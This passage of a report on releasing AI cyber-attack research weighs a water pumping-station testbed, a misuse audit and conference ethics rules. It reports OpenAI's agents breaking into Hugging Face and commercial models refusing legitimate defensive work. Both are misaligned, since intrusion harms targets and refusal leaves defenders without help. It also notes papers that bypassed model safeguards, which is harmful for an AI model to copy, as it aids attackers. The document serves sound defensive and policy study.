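A publisher has to rely on reports of real attacks to estimate the number of attackers. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described AI-powered hacking services and underground markets that sold models without their safeguards. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to public attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It named Artex as the framework getting the most attention, and listed Cairn and four others.

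The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. They did make attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run in large numbers, which mostly raises the number of attempts in the uplift formula.

A baseline should be dated because the evidence about attacks can change within weeks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks. The agency's head also expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). If that is right, a pumping-station testbed will become more useful to both water utilities and their attackers.

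Better public tools change the earlier calculation for the pumping station's executors. Suppose public frameworks and toolkits now let an attacker without the release build the agent software in 10 hours instead of 40, and the executors in 20 hours instead of 160. Adapting the attack to a real site still takes 100 hours.

| Invented figures | Old baseline | Late-2026 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per attempt without the release | 300 | 130 |
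| Hours per attempt with the release | 120 | 120 |
| Expected harm per year without the release | $400,000 | $923,000 |
| Uplift from the release | $600,000 | $77,000 |

The overall danger is greater in the right-hand column, but the release adds much less to it. This holds only if the public tools do the same job. If the station used an unusual controller that no public toolkit covers, the left-hand column would be more accurate.

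### What researchers report about misuse

Few researchers publish estimates like these. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audits 54 papers that present autonomous attack agents. Its current version covers papers from 2023 to mid-2026.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment, such as a sandbox | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 57% |
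| Release of the code, or of the prompts alone | 50% |
| Getting round a model's safeguards | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |

Concrete measures included restricting access, disclosing flaws and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Most safeguards protected the experiment but not anyone who might later be attacked with the same agent. Nine papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, but none reported telling the vendor.

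The audit covers only what researchers wrote, and they may have done more. For example, 43% of the papers didn't mention whether the code was available, and some of those teams may have withheld it for safety. Under the most generous assumptions, Happe and Cito could credit 70% of the papers with some measure against misuse, but this meant counting all unreleased code and generic advice to harden systems as measures.

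These percentages exclude benchmarks, so they don't describe testbeds. CyberDualEval is one benchmark paper that does discuss misuse. It reports releasing no trained model and attaching usage restrictions and warnings to the code. The security flaws it includes were already public.

### What the main security conferences required in 2026

Happe and Cito also compared the ethics rules of six security conferences. "Conditional" in the table means that a conference encourages an item or requires it only in some cases.

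| Conference | Titled ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Potential for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule |
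| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six can reject a paper on ethical grounds, although EuroS&P and AsiaCCS explain their expectations in only a sentence or two. USENIX Security asks for the most. Researchers must identify who could gain or suffer from the work, weigh the harms, and say why they went ahead. They must also describe their mitigations or list the risks they left in place.

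Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap they found, because researchers can meet most of the rules by describing a danger without reducing it. Only 37% of the audited papers had a separate ethics section, and adding one is easy. They propose that conferences ask directly about release conditions and help for defenders.

Conference review can also come too late. Of the 54 papers, 19 came from a search for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a conference. About two-thirds of those 19 released code or prompts. If a reviewer objects months later, rejecting the paper won't withdraw what is already public.

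### The dispute over stronger review

Happe and colleagues want journals and conferences to require a structured assessment of misuse alongside the methods section. It would cover how much the tool benefits defenders compared with attackers, the safeguards, whether anyone could reverse the release, and how easily others could deploy the tool. For the most dangerous capabilities, they suggest institutional boards that would judge, before publication, how a tool might spread. They compare this to biosafety levels.

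University ethics boards mostly don't judge releases before publication. They concentrate on harm to human participants, so experiments on isolated networks usually don't reach them. Happe and Cito identified nine papers that might have needed ethics review because of their participants or targets, and none reported one. Happe and Cito recommend involving a board whenever an agent can reach its target over the public internet. This rule would also have covered AISI's test in July 2026.

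The case against more restriction rests on what defenders need. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected most organisations, because a tailored attack on a small target was too expensive. It argues that agents remove that protection, and that neither safeguards in models nor restricted access will restore it. It concludes that defenders need capable attack agents of their own to predict what attackers will do, and benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, including steps that existing ones leave out.

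Experience with older tools gives this argument some support. A guest commentary from RUSI describes similar fears in the 2000s about Metasploit, sqlmap and Burp Suite. Attackers used all three, but serious defenders adopted them too, and they became standard equipment. The commentary also warns that such tools often do the most damage before defenders adapt. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature.

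Restrictions can also hinder defenders in an emergency. Saebo and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and the company switched to downloadable ones. In CyberDualEval, five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration, including all 157 at the two lower levels. The three downloadable models almost never refused, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks the researchers could check.

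Zhuo and colleagues want to confine attack agents to audited cyber ranges and pass the lessons on to agents that can only defend. Happe and colleagues accept that strong defences require research on attackers, and want the attack components kept behind controlled access. Both positions are compatible with releasing a benchmark openly while restricting access to the attack agent.

The remaining disagreement is whether a review board is worth the delay, since biology's review bodies took months over single papers. A board could limit the delay by reviewing only working attack software, details of real sites and unfixed flaws, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. Abstract simulators and defensive tools could be published without review. The board would still have little data for judging how much a release would help attackers, but at present the researchers who built the testbed usually make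 that judgement alone.

### A release review for the pumping station

Suppose the pumping station's team holds such a review with two outside colleagues, one from a water utility and the other a professional network tester. They compare each part of the release with what attackers could already download in December 2026.

| Part | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Could reveal a real utility's layout | Release the generator, which produces only invented sites |
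| Simulated dynamics | Real pump and alarm settings would make an attack plan more usable | Release with generic settings, delays and equipment faults |
| Observations | Exact detection rules would show which actions go unnoticed | Release with average rates of false alerts |
| Actions | An adapter could forward them to a real pump | Release, and state this limit in the documentation |
| Defender's executors | Little use without control of the network | Release |
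| Attacker's executors | Could save work on a real attack | Hold until the trial ends |
| Actuators | An agent could reach real equipment by accident | Release stubs and a closed network; keep the pump driver |
| Scorer | Others could use it to train an attacker | Release for the generic plant only |
| Reference solutions | The working version contains the exploit | Release the abstract steps; withhold the commands |
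| Logs | Contain attack inputs | Release with those inputs removed |
| Agent software | The attack agent could be pointed at other networks | Release the defender and an attacker that works only in the simulator; host the full attack agent |
| Exploit for computer 7 | Works on software that people still use | Send to the software's maker; withhold from everyone else for now |

The hardest decision is whether to release the attacker's executors. The tester argues that Artex already does most of what the executors do, so withholding them mainly hinders other researchers. The utility's engineer replies that Artex was not built for pump controllers. The team can test this in the trial by comparing the baseline's success rate with and without the executors. With 71 runs per condition, it won't detect an increase of only a percentage point or two, but it can still rule out a very large one. The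 team should decide before the trial how large an increase it would accept, so that the result can't influence the standard.

The computer 7 exploit is easier to judge because it is at level 4 and nobody outside the team is known to have it. Even a level 1 demonstration, which only crashes the program, would show attackers where to look, so it should also wait for the fix.

The overflow plan needs to be judged separately, because CyberDualEval's levels assume a software flaw and the plan is a series of ordinary pump commands. The engineer can judge how well it would work at a real station. The team can publish the plan if it depends on the invented tank's size. If it would overflow almost any tank of a common design, the team should first warn utilities and give them time to install a float switch.

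The reviewers should also repeat the assessment with a stronger model than the one in the paper. Users can replace a released agent's model at any time, and a safeguard that held against the old model may fail against the new one. Only 2 of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit acknowledged that better models would make their agents easier to abuse.

### Releasing in stages

The team can publish most of the testbed at once and the rest as it learns more.

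| When | What the team releases | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | All parts marked for release, and hashes of the withheld files | The closed-network test passes |
| About day 45 | A description of the flaw on computer 7 | CERT/CC publishes its note |
| Month 6 | The attacker's executors | The trial finds uplift below the agreed limit |
| Month 12 | The exploit, working solutions and full logs | Most users have installed the fix |

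If a condition is not met, the team records why and sets another date. It also watches for misuse of what it has already published, for example by searching security companies' reports for the unusual default values in its software. A report of misuse would be a reason to stop the next stage, but copies from the previous stage would stay in circulation, as they did with CyberStrikeAI.

Because nobody can undo publication, a short delay can be worthwhile even for a file that is probably harmless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the executors would bring $200,000 of benefit a year for three years, with a 10% chance that they also cause $600,000 of extra harm a year.

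| Choice | Expected value over three years |
|---|---|
| Release now | $600,000 − 10% × $1,800,000 = $420,000 |
| Wait six months, learn whether they are harmful, and release only if they are not | 90% × $500,000 = $450,000 |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, and release anyway | $500,000 − 10% × $1,500,000 = $350,000 |

With these figures, waiting to learn is better than immediate release only if the chance of harm is above about 8%. The calculation assumes that six months of testing would give a definite answer. A real trial would leave some doubt, which makes waiting less valuable. A delay with no trial costs the team $70,000 compared with releasing the executors immediately.
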